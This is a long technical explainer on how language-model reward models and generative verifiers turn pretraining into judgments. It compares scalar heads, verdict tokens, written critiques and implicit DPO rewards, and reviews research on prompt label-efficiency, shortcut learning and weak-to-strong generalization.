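# Asking language models for value judgments in words: what pretraining adds to reward models, constitutional critique and generative verifiers

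## Four ways to get a judgment out of a language model

A reward model is a program that judges how good a reply to a request is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other AI systems because nobody has a formula for a kind or honest answer, and people grade too slowly to keep up with a training run. Almost every reward model is built from a language model, a program that has learned to predict text. Developers can either attach a new numerical output and train it on human judgments, or put the question to the model in words and take the judgment from the words it predicts. The second method makes more direct use of what the model learned from text before anyone trained it to judge, including things nobody meant to teach it.

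### Next-token prediction

Language models handle text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, code, books and academic papers. They adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Dolma, a pretraining collection published in full, holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of the public web.

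*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses sentences with a missing last word to show what a model learns from predicting the next word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires some literary history. A model that often sees "The professor said that he" may also come to link professors with men. The same training produces all three results, and no step in it separates knowledge from prejudice.

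For what follows it helps to split the model in two, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, do. A large neural network, the backbone, turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden representation, h. An output layer then turns h into word probabilities. This layer (the "unembedding matrix", U) has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row with h gives that token's raw score, or logit, z = U·h. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

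π(token v | text) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w), summed over every token w in the vocabulary.

The probability of a reply y to a request x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it. To generate text, the software picks a token from the model's next-token distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

Many tasks that do not look like prediction can be written as next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of sentiment classification. After the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", one compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" and picks the more probable word. The model needs no new part for this, because the answer is text and the existing output layer supplies it. This method works better after instruction tuning, a further round of next-token training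 on requests paired with suitable responses.

### What a reward model is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, their choices train a reward model, and the reward model's scores then train a second model, the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards, except that in RLHF developers have to learn the rewards from people. A developer can also use a reward model more simply, by sampling several replies to one request and keeping the one with the highest score. In both uses the reward model's quirks matter, because training and selection favour whatever it scores highly, whether or not people would.

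One example can illustrate all the formats. A user writes that a close friend has asked what she thought of his first novel. She found it dull, and he is sending it to publishers next week. She asks whether she should lie. Reply A tells her to be honest but gentle, and to start with the chapters that worked. Reply B tells her to say she loved it, because he is nervous and the book is finished. A human annotator prefers A. The two replies and the annotator's label form a preference pair.

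*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward models into three families: a language model with a linear scoring layer, a language model that judges by predicting text, and a language model whose probabilities for the replies themselves serve as rewards. The second family includes judges that answer at once and judges that reason in writing first. These two differ enough in compute and behaviour to treat separately, which makes four formats.

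### A new output that returns a number

The developer removes the output layer U and puts a single row of numbers, u, in its place. The request and one reply go through the backbone, and the score is

r(x, y) = u·h,

where h is usually the hidden representation at the last token of the reply. This is a scalar-head reward model, also called discriminative.

An annotator's choice between A and B does not say what number either reply should get, so training needs a link between numbers and choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for analysing paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through turns this into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the observed choices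 as probable as it can, by minimising

loss = −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

over all pairs, with r⁺ for the preferred reply and r⁻ for the other. Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.8 and B a score of 0.6. It then predicts that an annotator picks A with probability 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. Had the annotator picked B, the loss would be 1.46 and the correction to the weights correspondingly larger. Only the gap counts. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself.

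The new part is u. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes it as "a randomly initialized linear head", added to a model that could already write summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) likewise replaces the unembedding layer with a projection to one number. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an h of 4,096 numbers, u holds only 4,096 numbers, compared with about 410 million in U. But without U the model can no longer produce words, and the standard tools for looking inside language models, which index their results by token, stop working. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, therefore rebuilds those tools from scratch.

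### The probability of a verdict token

Alternatively the developer leaves the model whole and appends a question. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, use "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", since their judges check solutions to reasoning problems. For the novel it might be "Is this good advice (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of one token:

r(x, y) = π(Yes | x, y, question).

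Ordinary next-token training raises the probability of "Yes" after good replies and of "No" after bad ones, with the loss −ln π(Yes | x, y⁺, question) − ln π(No | x, y⁻, question).

The question can also present both replies at once. In *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks which of two replies is better on quality, relevance and clarity, and tells the model to return "A" for the first or "B" for the second. When the first is better, the loss is −ln π(A | prompt, x, both replies). The order of the replies can sway the verdict, a problem that scalar heads do not have, so Wang and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and average the probability that the reply in question wins. To score a single reply, they have the model generate another to compare it with.

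Nothing in this format starts from random numbers. Why that matters shows up in a little algebra. Under the softmax, the log of the odds of "Yes" against "No" is the difference between their two logits, so

ln [π(Yes) / π(No)] = (U_Yes − U_No)·h.

The verdict's logit difference, (U_Yes − U_No)·h, has the same form as the scalar head's u·h, so it is also a linear reading of the hidden representation. If "A" and "B" are the only options, the training loss becomes the Bradley–Terry loss on the two logits. The scalar head's u starts as random numbers, whereas U_Yes − U_No is learned in pretraining, from text where "yes" and "no" follow many questions that people asked and answered. The h differs too, because it now follows an explicit question and carries whatever the backbone has computed towards answering it.

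A developer can even skip the training and simply prompt an existing model for its verdict, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge.

### A written critique before the verdict

Here the model first generates a critique c of the reply, and the verdict token comes after it:

r(x, y) = π(Yes | x, y, c, question), with c sampled from the model itself.

The critique is now part of the text from which the model predicts the verdict. For reply B it might note that the friend sends the book off next week, so that false praise would cost him his last chance to revise. Another sample might dwell on his nerves and end in "Yes". To smooth out such accidents Zhang and colleagues generate K critiques, 32 by default, and average the probability of "Yes" across them:

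r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ π(Yes | x, y, c_k, question).

Getting a single score this way requires generating 32 passages of text, but a scalar head has no comparable way to apply more computation to a hard case.

As with the bare verdict token, every weight comes from the base model, the pretrained (and often instruction-tuned) model that the developer started from. Any training is again next-token training, on critiques that people or other models wrote. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares judges that write a short critique and then choose A or B. A judge that is only prompted depends more on its instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt that asks for a brief explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because whoever wrote it expected these to bias the model otherwise.

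*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, points out that a critique can include a grade such as 3 out of 5, the reasons for it, and suggestions for improving the reply. Critiques can also be combined with a scalar head. In *MM-RLHF* (2025), the model writes a critique, and a separate scoring head computes a number from the request, the reply and the critique. The scoring head is a new part that has to be trained, but it works on reasoning the language model has already written out.

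### The probability of the reply itself

The last format asks no question at all. It compares how probable the reply is under the model in training with how probable it is under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model from before the training began:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with β a fixed positive number. This is a response-likelihood reward, or implicit reward. The raw probability alone would be a poor score, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one and so counts against long replies. The ratio takes out whatever the two models share.

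*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows how the formula follows from the mathematics of RLHF. Suppose a policy maximises some reward r, minus a penalty of strength β for diverging from the reference model. The optimal policy gives each reply the probability π_ref(y | x)·exp(r/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the expression above plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same for replies A and B, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one reward from the other. Any fine-tuned model therefore defines a reward for which it would be the optimal policy.

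Training uses the same preference pairs and the same loss as the scalar head, with this r in place of u·h. The best-known version is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The reward is a sum over tokens. If reply A has 60 tokens and training makes each of them 5% more probable than under the reference model, then with β = 0.1 its reward is about 0.29. This format adds no new parts, since both models come from the same pretrained weights, but the same model now judges and writes the replies. A higher reward for reply A means a higher probability of generating reply A word for word, and this tie to exact wording is a weakness of the format.

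### Where pretraining enters

A developer who picks the scalar head has not opted out of pretraining. All four judges start from pretrained weights, and Razin and colleagues stress that a scalar-head judge and a response-likelihood judge can share their data, their loss and their base model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. Their analysis of the scalar head also shows how pretraining gets in. With the backbone frozen, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other reply in proportion to

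h·(h⁺ − h⁻),

where h belongs to the other reply and h⁺ and h⁻ to the pair. So if pretraining has placed gentle honesty about a novel near gentle honesty about a business plan, a label on the first also raises the score of the second. If pretraining has mostly grouped replies by tone, the label teaches the judge to like a warm tone.

The formats differ most clearly before any training on labels. A scalar head with random numbers in u ranks replies A and B arbitrarily. A response-likelihood judge gives both a score of zero, because π and π_ref are still the same model and the log of their ratio is zero. In both formats, pretraining affects how the judge generalizes from labels to new cases, but it doesn't yet provide a usable judgment of A and B. A judge that answers in words can rank the two replies without any labels, sometimes with great confidence, and can write a paragraph of reasons.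 Training on labels then corrects or confirms the judgments it already makes.

### What the prior contains

That view is part of the model's pretraining prior, which is what the model is disposed to output or represent as true about a case before it receives any labels for the judging task. The name is slightly loose because many base models have also been instruction-tuned, and their prior includes what they learned from that too.

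Some of what pretraining adds is knowledge of facts and norms. Text on the web covers what publishers do with a dull manuscript, what people mean by a white lie, and how friends tend to react when they discover one. A judge with this knowledge can identify why the deadline matters in the novel case without any labels about publishing. But the norms are those of the people who wrote the text. Barolo warns that patterns common in the training data become common in the output while rare ones stay rare, and lists marginalised communities and the Global South among the subjects on which current models are less reliable. Cultures probably also differ on candour between friends.

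A prior can also carry value leanings. Two people may agree on every fact about the novel and still disagree over whether the friend's feelings outweigh his chance to fix the book. Base models have such leanings too. Some reward models favour words about freedom and achievement, while others favour words about love and friendship, and Christian and colleagues trace this difference to the language models they were built on.

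A model's probabilities also reflect habits of wording that have nothing to do with the facts or with what matters. A model may assign a higher probability to "honesty is the best policy" than to a less familiar sentence with the same content, or to "A" than to "B" regardless of what the two letters stand for. In a format that takes its score from token probabilities, these habits can directly affect the judgment.

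The three are hard to separate, so a developer who wants only the knowledge has no simple way to exclude the rest. The phrase "The professor said that he", for example, teaches a model something true about older English prose, something unfair about professors, and a likely next word.

All the research on these judges raises the question of when the prior from pretraining brings a judge closer to the values its developers meant to teach, and when it replaces those values. Suppose a developer has 500 labelled pairs about everyday honesty, and none resembles a dying man asking whether his brother has forgiven him. The labels don't determine the judgment in that case, so the prior largely will. If the result matches what the annotators would have chosen, the developer has gained a correct judgment without paying for a label. If not, the judge is applying some other value under the name of honesty.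 She can't tell which has happened from accuracy on the 500 pairs, because a judge can match all of them in either case.

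## Why asking in words saves labelled examples

A judge that answers "Is this good advice (Yes/No)?" is a text classifier. A developer can build a text classifier by giving a language model a new numerical output or by asking it a question in words. Researchers compared the two methods some years before they made the same comparison for reward models. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models with a few hundred million weights, tiny by current standards. Their numbers are dated, but they still give a good idea of how many labelled examples a developer saves by posing a task in a model's native format, where the answer is text the model predicts with its existing output layer.

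### What a question is worth in labels

*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) provides the most direct comparison. It tests two ways of turning roberta-large into a classifier. Roberta-large is a masked language model with 355 million weights, pretrained to fill in blanked-out words anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. The first method trains a new layer, called a head, that returns a class. The second wraps the text in a question and leaves a blank for the answer. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the model read the passage, the words "Based on the previous passage", the question and then a blank. The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in the blank gave the answer, as with a verdict token.

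They trained both versions on eight tasks, from ten labelled examples up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size and 1,892 runs in all. This gives each version a curve of accuracy against number of labels. At any accuracy that both versions reach, the horizontal distance between the curves is the number of extra labels the head needed to get there. The question's "worth" is the average of that distance.

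On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the question was worth about 3,500 labels. On BoolQ it was worth 752. It helped on seven of the eight tasks, although on two of them the uncertainty was nearly as large as the effect. The exception was WiC, where the model decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and needed 424 more labels with the question than without it.

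To find out where the saving came from, Le Scao and Rush kept the question but replaced the answer words with random first names. The model might have to fill the blank with one name for "yes" and another for "no". The names have no meaning for the task until the model learns one from the labelled examples, so any remaining advantage cannot come from the meaning of the answer words.

| Task | Question over head | Real answer words over names | Question with names over head |
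|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE (entailment, two classes) | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (entailment, 250 examples) | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

On CB and RTE, which have few labelled examples, the answer words account for nearly all of the advantage or more, but on MNLI they account for almost none. Le Scao and Rush conclude that with enough data the model learns what the names stand for and still benefits from the wording around the blank.

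It is less clear that the wording helps because the model understands it. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for RTE and trained models on 4 to 256 examples. Some templates asked the right question, while others put an irrelevant sentence about overcooked bonito flakes between the two texts. The models learned equally fast with both. The answer words mattered far more. Swapping "yes" and "no", so that "no" meant entailment, cut median accuracy after 32 examples by 22.2 points. With arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", many models struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples.

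On MNLI, the prompt still saved 3,355 labels when the answer words were first names, so that saving cannot come from the answer words. It probably doesn't come from the model reading the question as an instruction either. It more likely comes from the blank, because pretraining has taught the network to gather there whatever in the surrounding text bears on the missing word. Consistent with this, Webson and Pavlick found that templates with no wording did badly overall, but that once the model had 32 examples, it learned nearly as fast with some that simply put the blank between the two sentences as it did with proper questions.

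The pretrained output layer also seems useful in itself. In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) froze the rest of GPT-2 and trained only this layer, starting from its pretrained values. That often beat other ways of tuning the model to predict a label. They also reduced the dependence on the choice of answer words by reversing the prediction. GPT-2 predicted a film review from "It was great", rather than "It was great" from the review, so every word of the review counted as evidence. With a handful of examples in the prompt and no training, the best version of this reversed method beat the best ordinary one by 3.1 points on average, and by 7.2 points in the worst case.

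Models have become much better at following instructions since 2021, so a judge in 2026 is presumably more sensitive to what its question means. Even in 2021, the largest instruction-tuned model that Webson and Pavlick tried responded to the meaning of its template before any further training. Its understanding was imperfect, though, since it scored 78% on RTE both when they asked a proper question and when they asked whether the text was grammatical.

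### Why a completed sentence is nearly a classifier

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, explain why good next-word prediction should make classification easy. Comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" after a film review already classifies it, much as "positive" and "negative" did in Jurafsky and Martin's example. The trouble is that almost all the probability goes to words like "The" that start another sentence. If one appends "This movie is", the probability moves to adjectives. A classifier can then give each word w in the vocabulary a weight v(w), positive for "good" and negative for "boring", and take the sign of

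score = Σ v(w)·p(w | review, "This movie is").

This is a linear function of the model's output probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some choice of weights, none larger than B in size, achieves a classification loss of at most τ when the probabilities are the true ones. For a real model, whose next-word loss exceeds the best possible by ε, they prove that

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

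Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the pretraining text covers the task's texts. If film reviews made up a thousandth of the pretraining text, γ would be 0.001, because in the worst case the model could have made all its prediction errors on reviews.

A well-chosen question lowers the bound by reducing the size of the weights needed. Suppose the telling adjectives receive 1% of the probability without a prompt. The weights must then be about 100 for the score to reach a size of 1. If the prompt raises the adjectives' share to 50%, weights of about 2 are enough. B falls by a factor of 50, and so does the part of the bound that comes from the model's imperfect predictions.

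Saunshi and colleagues tested the idea on a small GPT-2 with short film reviews. A linear classifier using only the probabilities of at most 30 chosen words labelled 82.6% of the reviews correctly, and 85.4% when a prompt was added. Fine-tuning the whole model with the prompt reached 92.3%. So a few dozen output probabilities contain most of the information the task needs.

The theorem doesn't cover the number of labels, but it suggests why asking in words needs fewer of them. If 30 words are enough, and anyone can guess that "good" deserves a positive weight, then little is left to learn from labels, whereas a randomly initialized head starts without any such guess.

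*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to training that changes the whole network. It considers tasks whose prompt suits pretraining so well that a sufficiently large pretrained model would already answer correctly. The errors that drive training are then small, and the network only has to change slightly. Each training example shifts the answer on a new text in proportion to the similarity between the example and the text, which pretraining has already fixed. The h·(h⁺ − h⁻) rule for a scalar head on a frozen backbone is a simple case of this. A random head can't meet the condition of already answering correctly, however good the network underneath is.

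With 16 or 64 examples per class, predictions from these fixed similarities came close to real fine-tuning on 12 of 14 tasks. On eight of those, training also behaved as the theory describes. The close match depended on the prompt. On some tasks, the two methods differed by only 3 points with a prompt but by as many as 16 without one.

Le Scao and Rush measured the largest saving on MNLI, but it is also one of the tasks where Malladi and colleagues found that the theory fits badly. Malladi and colleagues suspect the prompt, since putting "Maybe" between two sentences often produces ungrammatical text, but they also write of a "deeper mystery" around entailment. The theory therefore explains sentiment tasks, where the answer naturally continues the text, better than tasks that require comparing two texts. Judging whether a reply serves a request looks more like comparing two texts.

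In experiments with newer models, answering in words has not always beaten using a head. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares the two methods across 20 modern model families on two patent-classification tasks. When each patent had a single label, a head did as well as generated labels or better, with at most 25 million trainable weights. When patents had several labels, generating them was competitive but required at least 100 million. *Koa-decision* (2026) reports that models answering with a single label token match or surpass older models with heads on data that mix text with images or sound. The older models also have a different architecture, so the result may not be due to the output format alone. *VRLLM* (2026) describes a model that reads table rows as text and predicts the token 0 or 1, but it trains on more than 100 million records, so saving labels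 is not the aim. The saving matters when labels are scarce. On RTE, Webson and Pavlick confirm that heads and questions reach similar accuracy once the model has trained on all 2,490 examples.

### The prior as a stock of imaginary labels

If asking a question in words replaces some number of labelled examples, we can think of the pretraining prior as labels the model has already seen. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

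A developer wants a judge to learn how often annotators prefer a softened answer to a blunt one, in cases like the friend's dull novel. Pretraining has left the model expecting 70%, and it holds to this as firmly as if it had already seen 100 labels, 70 of them for the softened answer. Statisticians call such imaginary observations pseudo-counts. The real annotators choose the softened answer only 30% of the time. After n real labels the estimate is, on average,

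(70 + 0.3n) / (100 + n).

That gives 0.50 after 100 labels, which favours neither side, even though the annotators have a clear view. After 900 labels it gives 0.34.

If the prior mean is instead 35%, with the same weight, the estimate becomes (35 + 0.3n) / (100 + n), which is close to the true rate of 0.30 from the start. The table also shows the typical error, measured as the root-mean-square distance from the true rate, which includes random variation in which annotators answer.

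| Real labels | Error from labels alone | Prior of 0.70: estimate (error) | Prior of 0.35: estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.633 (0.334) | 0.342 (0.045) |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.500 (0.201) | 0.325 (0.034) |
| 900 | 0.015 | 0.340 (0.042) | 0.305 (0.015) |

With 20 labels, the good prior cuts the error by more than half and the bad one triples it. A prior does not have to be exactly right to help. Comparing the mean squared errors with and without it shows that a prior with the weight of m labels reduces the error as long as

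(prior mean − p)² < p(1 − p)·(1/n + 2/m),

where p is the true rate. In this example the prior may be off by up to 0.12 when there are 20 labels and by up to 0.08 when there are 100. Had it the weight of 1,000 labels, the limit at 100 labels would be 0.05. A strongly held prior has to be more accurate to be worth having.

The WiC result seems to come from a misleading prior. Almost all of the loss appeared when the model used meaningful answer words. With first names instead, it performed about as well as the head, although the uncertainties are wide.

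A real model's prior varies in both value and strength across kinds of cases. It may be nearly impossible to shift on one kind and absent on another, and the developer can't look up which. Part of the prior also comes from the answer word itself, regardless of the preceding text, and developers can partly divide that out. For reward models, Christian and colleagues have measured how an inherited value bias shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows.

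### When the labels mislead

The labels discussed so far have been correct but few. A model can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels if the sample leaves out the cases that would contradict it.

MNLI contains hardly any pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first without following from it. A model can therefore do well by answering "yes" whenever the words overlap, but it will also conclude that "the mouse chased the cat" follows from "the cat chased the mouse". *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) tested roberta-large for this shortcut with HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose it. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS when prompted with a question. After fine-tuning on 512 labels per class, it scored 84.3% on MNLI, but its HANS score fell to 54.8%,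 close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the HANS pairs with plain word overlap, it got every true entailment right and fewer than 10% of the others. The same thing happened with pairs of questions that share their words but differ in meaning.

The untrained model was a weak classifier, and 62.6% is not a high score. But on the cases the labels left open, its prior was better than what the labels taught it. Utama and colleagues then tried to keep more of that prior. They added a penalty to the training loss proportional to

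Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight of the network and θᵢ* its pretrained value. This raised the HANS score to 60.2% and cost 1.6 points on MNLI. In the terms of the pseudo-count example, the penalty gives the prior more weight. A conventional head, trained without the penalty, scored 52.6% on HANS, so the question format by itself offered little protection.

Asking a question reduces the number of labels needed, but the trained model can still rely on a shortcut. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) trained roberta-large with a question on only 16 MNLI examples per class. On HANS, it scored 98.7% where the shortcut gives the right answer and 7.4% where it doesn't.

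The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because in both the trained model relies on the shortcut. The average of 98.7% and 7.4% is 53%, close to the 54.8% that Utama and colleagues found after training on many more labels. The protection they describe applies to a model that has not moved far from its pretrained weights, and 48 labels can be enough to move it. This doesn't happen with every task. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, Kavumba and colleagues found that models trained on up to 32 examples did not exploit giveaways in the answer choices alone. The models did exploit giveaways that linked the choices to the premise. After training on eight examples, they scored 83.0% when those giveaways were present and 55.7% when they were absent.

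For a judge of honesty, a warm tone might be the equivalent of word overlap. If the warmer reply is also the more honest one in nearly all of the developer's 500 pairs, training on those pairs can make the model misjudge exceptions that it judged correctly after pretraining.

### Learning from a weaker judge

Labels can also be outright wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for a future in which people have to judge work they can't fully check. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. They also trained a large model on correct labels, and measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and that model's score the student recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct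 labels scores 80% and the student scores 62%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On ordinary language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of a very large gap. It would have recovered nothing by simply copying its teacher, so some of what it learned in pretraining must have overridden the teacher's mistakes. On reward modelling, with data from ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%. When the student was far larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the teacher's errors.

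Before showing the student any preferences, Burns and colleagues trained it on next-token prediction over the conversations in the reward data, including both good and bad replies. This extra step recovered roughly 10–20% more of the gap, even though the model that sets the upper limit got the same training. They argue that predicting the text makes the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model, so that poor labels are enough to pick them out. The result supports language modelling before judging. It is weaker evidence for asking for verdicts in words, because the extra step changed the student's preparation and not the form of its answer. Some of the replies also came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up some of their ability from the text.

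Another of their methods comes closer to relying entirely on the prior. They added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, including where it disagrees with the teacher. On language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method only makes sense where the student's own predictions tend to be right. On questions of value, an inherited bias could also make the student confident.

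Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain mathematically how a weak teacher can bring out what a student has partly learned. They represent a prompt and reply as a list of d numbers and assume that the quality to be judged depends on one direction in that space. Pretraining narrows this direction to a smaller region of dimension s but doesn't identify it. They prove that the student can find it from a number of weakly labelled examples that grows as s^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, whereas a learner without this pretraining needs at least on the order of 10,000. The proof covers two-layer networks with random inputs and a teacher whose direction is already nearly correct, and the teacher's error limits how accurate the student can become. It also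 assumes that pretraining has identified the correct region, so it doesn't apply if that region leaves out what the annotators care about.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on current reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained scalar-head reward models with 8 billion weights on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested them on other datasets meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness. Reward models that had learned one dataset well often did poorly on another. Le and colleagues therefore penalised differences between the reward model's hidden representations and those of the pretrained model, much as Utama and colleagues had penalised changes in the weights.

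In one experiment, Llama models learned from the HelpSteer3 dataset. After ordinary training, the student was more accurate than its teacher by 1.7 points on that dataset and 1.5 points on another, Anthropic Helpful. The new penalty raised those margins to 3.6 and 8.2 points. The older penalty on weights raised them to 2.7 and 4.2 points, and it did better than the new penalty on a third dataset. These judges return a number, so a developer who uses a scalar head can also benefit from protecting what the model learned in pretraining.

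Relying more heavily on the strong model's own judgment gave inconsistent results. In one method Le and colleagues tested, the pretrained strong model writes out principles and reasons, and the weak model uses them to pick a label. On the same Llama task, the student trained this way beat its teacher by almost 10 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 15.7 points below it on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was supposed to learn. The written reasons may have brought in the strong model's general idea of helpfulness at the expense of what HelpSteer3's annotators wanted.

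Le and colleagues also tried three strengths of the penalty, and the weakest worked best. In one case no setting helped. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 remained less accurate than its much smaller teacher on Anthropic Helpful, whatever the strength of the penalty and whichever layer they applied it to. The datasets differ in their prompts, replies and annotators, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference is responsible. If the annotators meant different things by "helpful", a student that has seen only one group's choices can't learn what the other group wanted, except where its prior happens to agree with them.

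## Generative verifiers: judging answers that can be checked

Mathematics is a convenient place to test judges that answer in words, because the answer to a word problem is right or wrong for everyone, while people can mean different things by "helpful". Much of the research on written critiques therefore comes from mathematics, and later work builds on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their verifiers answer in text, the model's native format, which can help in two ways. The verdict is a word the model already knows how to predict, and the model can write out its reasoning before giving it. A scalar head allows neither. The two effects differ a lot in size and in the compute they require, so they are best considered separately.

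### Training on written critiques

Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, writes up to 32 solutions to a maths problem, and the solution the verifier scores highest is used as the answer (best-of-N selection). Zhang and colleagues built their verifiers from Gemma, a family of small Google models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and trained them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. An automatic checker labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

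The simpler verifier answers the Yes/No question straight away, with a bare verdict token. Because this verifier can still write text, Zhang and colleagues also trained it to solve problems:

loss = loss(verdicts) + λ·loss(correct solutions).

Both terms are ordinary next-token losses, and λ was 1/4 for GSM8K. Imitating correct solutions improved the verifiers on every task, but too much imitation made them worse. Training on critiques also made the models better at solving problems.

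The other verifier writes a critique after the words "Let's verify step by step" and then answers the question. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini write the critiques used to train it. They showed Gemini each solution with a reference solution, which was another of Gemini's own attempts that had reached the correct answer, and told it to use the reference to find any wrong step. Selecting critiques by verdict alone would have kept many poor ones, since a guess is right half the time.

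They then threw out critiques with the wrong verdict. They also threw out all critiques of a solution unless more than half of them agreed with the automatic checker, because the checker makes mistakes too, such as passing a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. The training examples left out the reference solution, so the verifier learned to write critiques without one. It still writes "Expected Answer" after many steps, and then has to work out what that step should have been.

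### A wrong answer that the scalar head accepts

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. In the solution, the bundle costs 80% of $10, or $8, and Tim saves $42. This is wrong because $10 is the price of each service, so the bundle costs $16 and Tim saves $34.

The scalar head gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier wrote that the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it, and marked the step as incorrect. Its probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 critiques, was 0.0015. The wrong solution reads just like a correct one, and a scalar head has to detect the error in a single pass through the network. Once the critique contains $16, the model only has to compare it with $8.

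Some critiques are partly wrong even when the verdict is right. In another problem, Carol spends 90 minutes of a 7.5-hour project on editing, and the solution divides 90 by 7.5 to get 12% when the answer is 20%. The scalar head gave the solution 0.84 and the generative verifier gave it 0.25. But in the critique that Zhang and colleagues print, the verifier also faults the previous step for not converting the 90 minutes into hours, although the solution had converted them correctly.

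### How much comes from the format and how much from the reasoning

With the critique-writing verifier, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The starting figures are the generator's accuracy with a single unaided solution, so the gains include what any decent verifier would add. Zhang and colleagues also compare the verifier with a scalar head on four subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They trained all the verifiers only on grade-school problems.

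| Subject | One solution, no verifier | Scalar head | Written critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

In abstract algebra, the scalar head provides 12.1 of the 15.6 points and the critiques add the other 3.5. In elementary mathematics the critiques add only 0.5, so they seem to help more on problems further from the training data.

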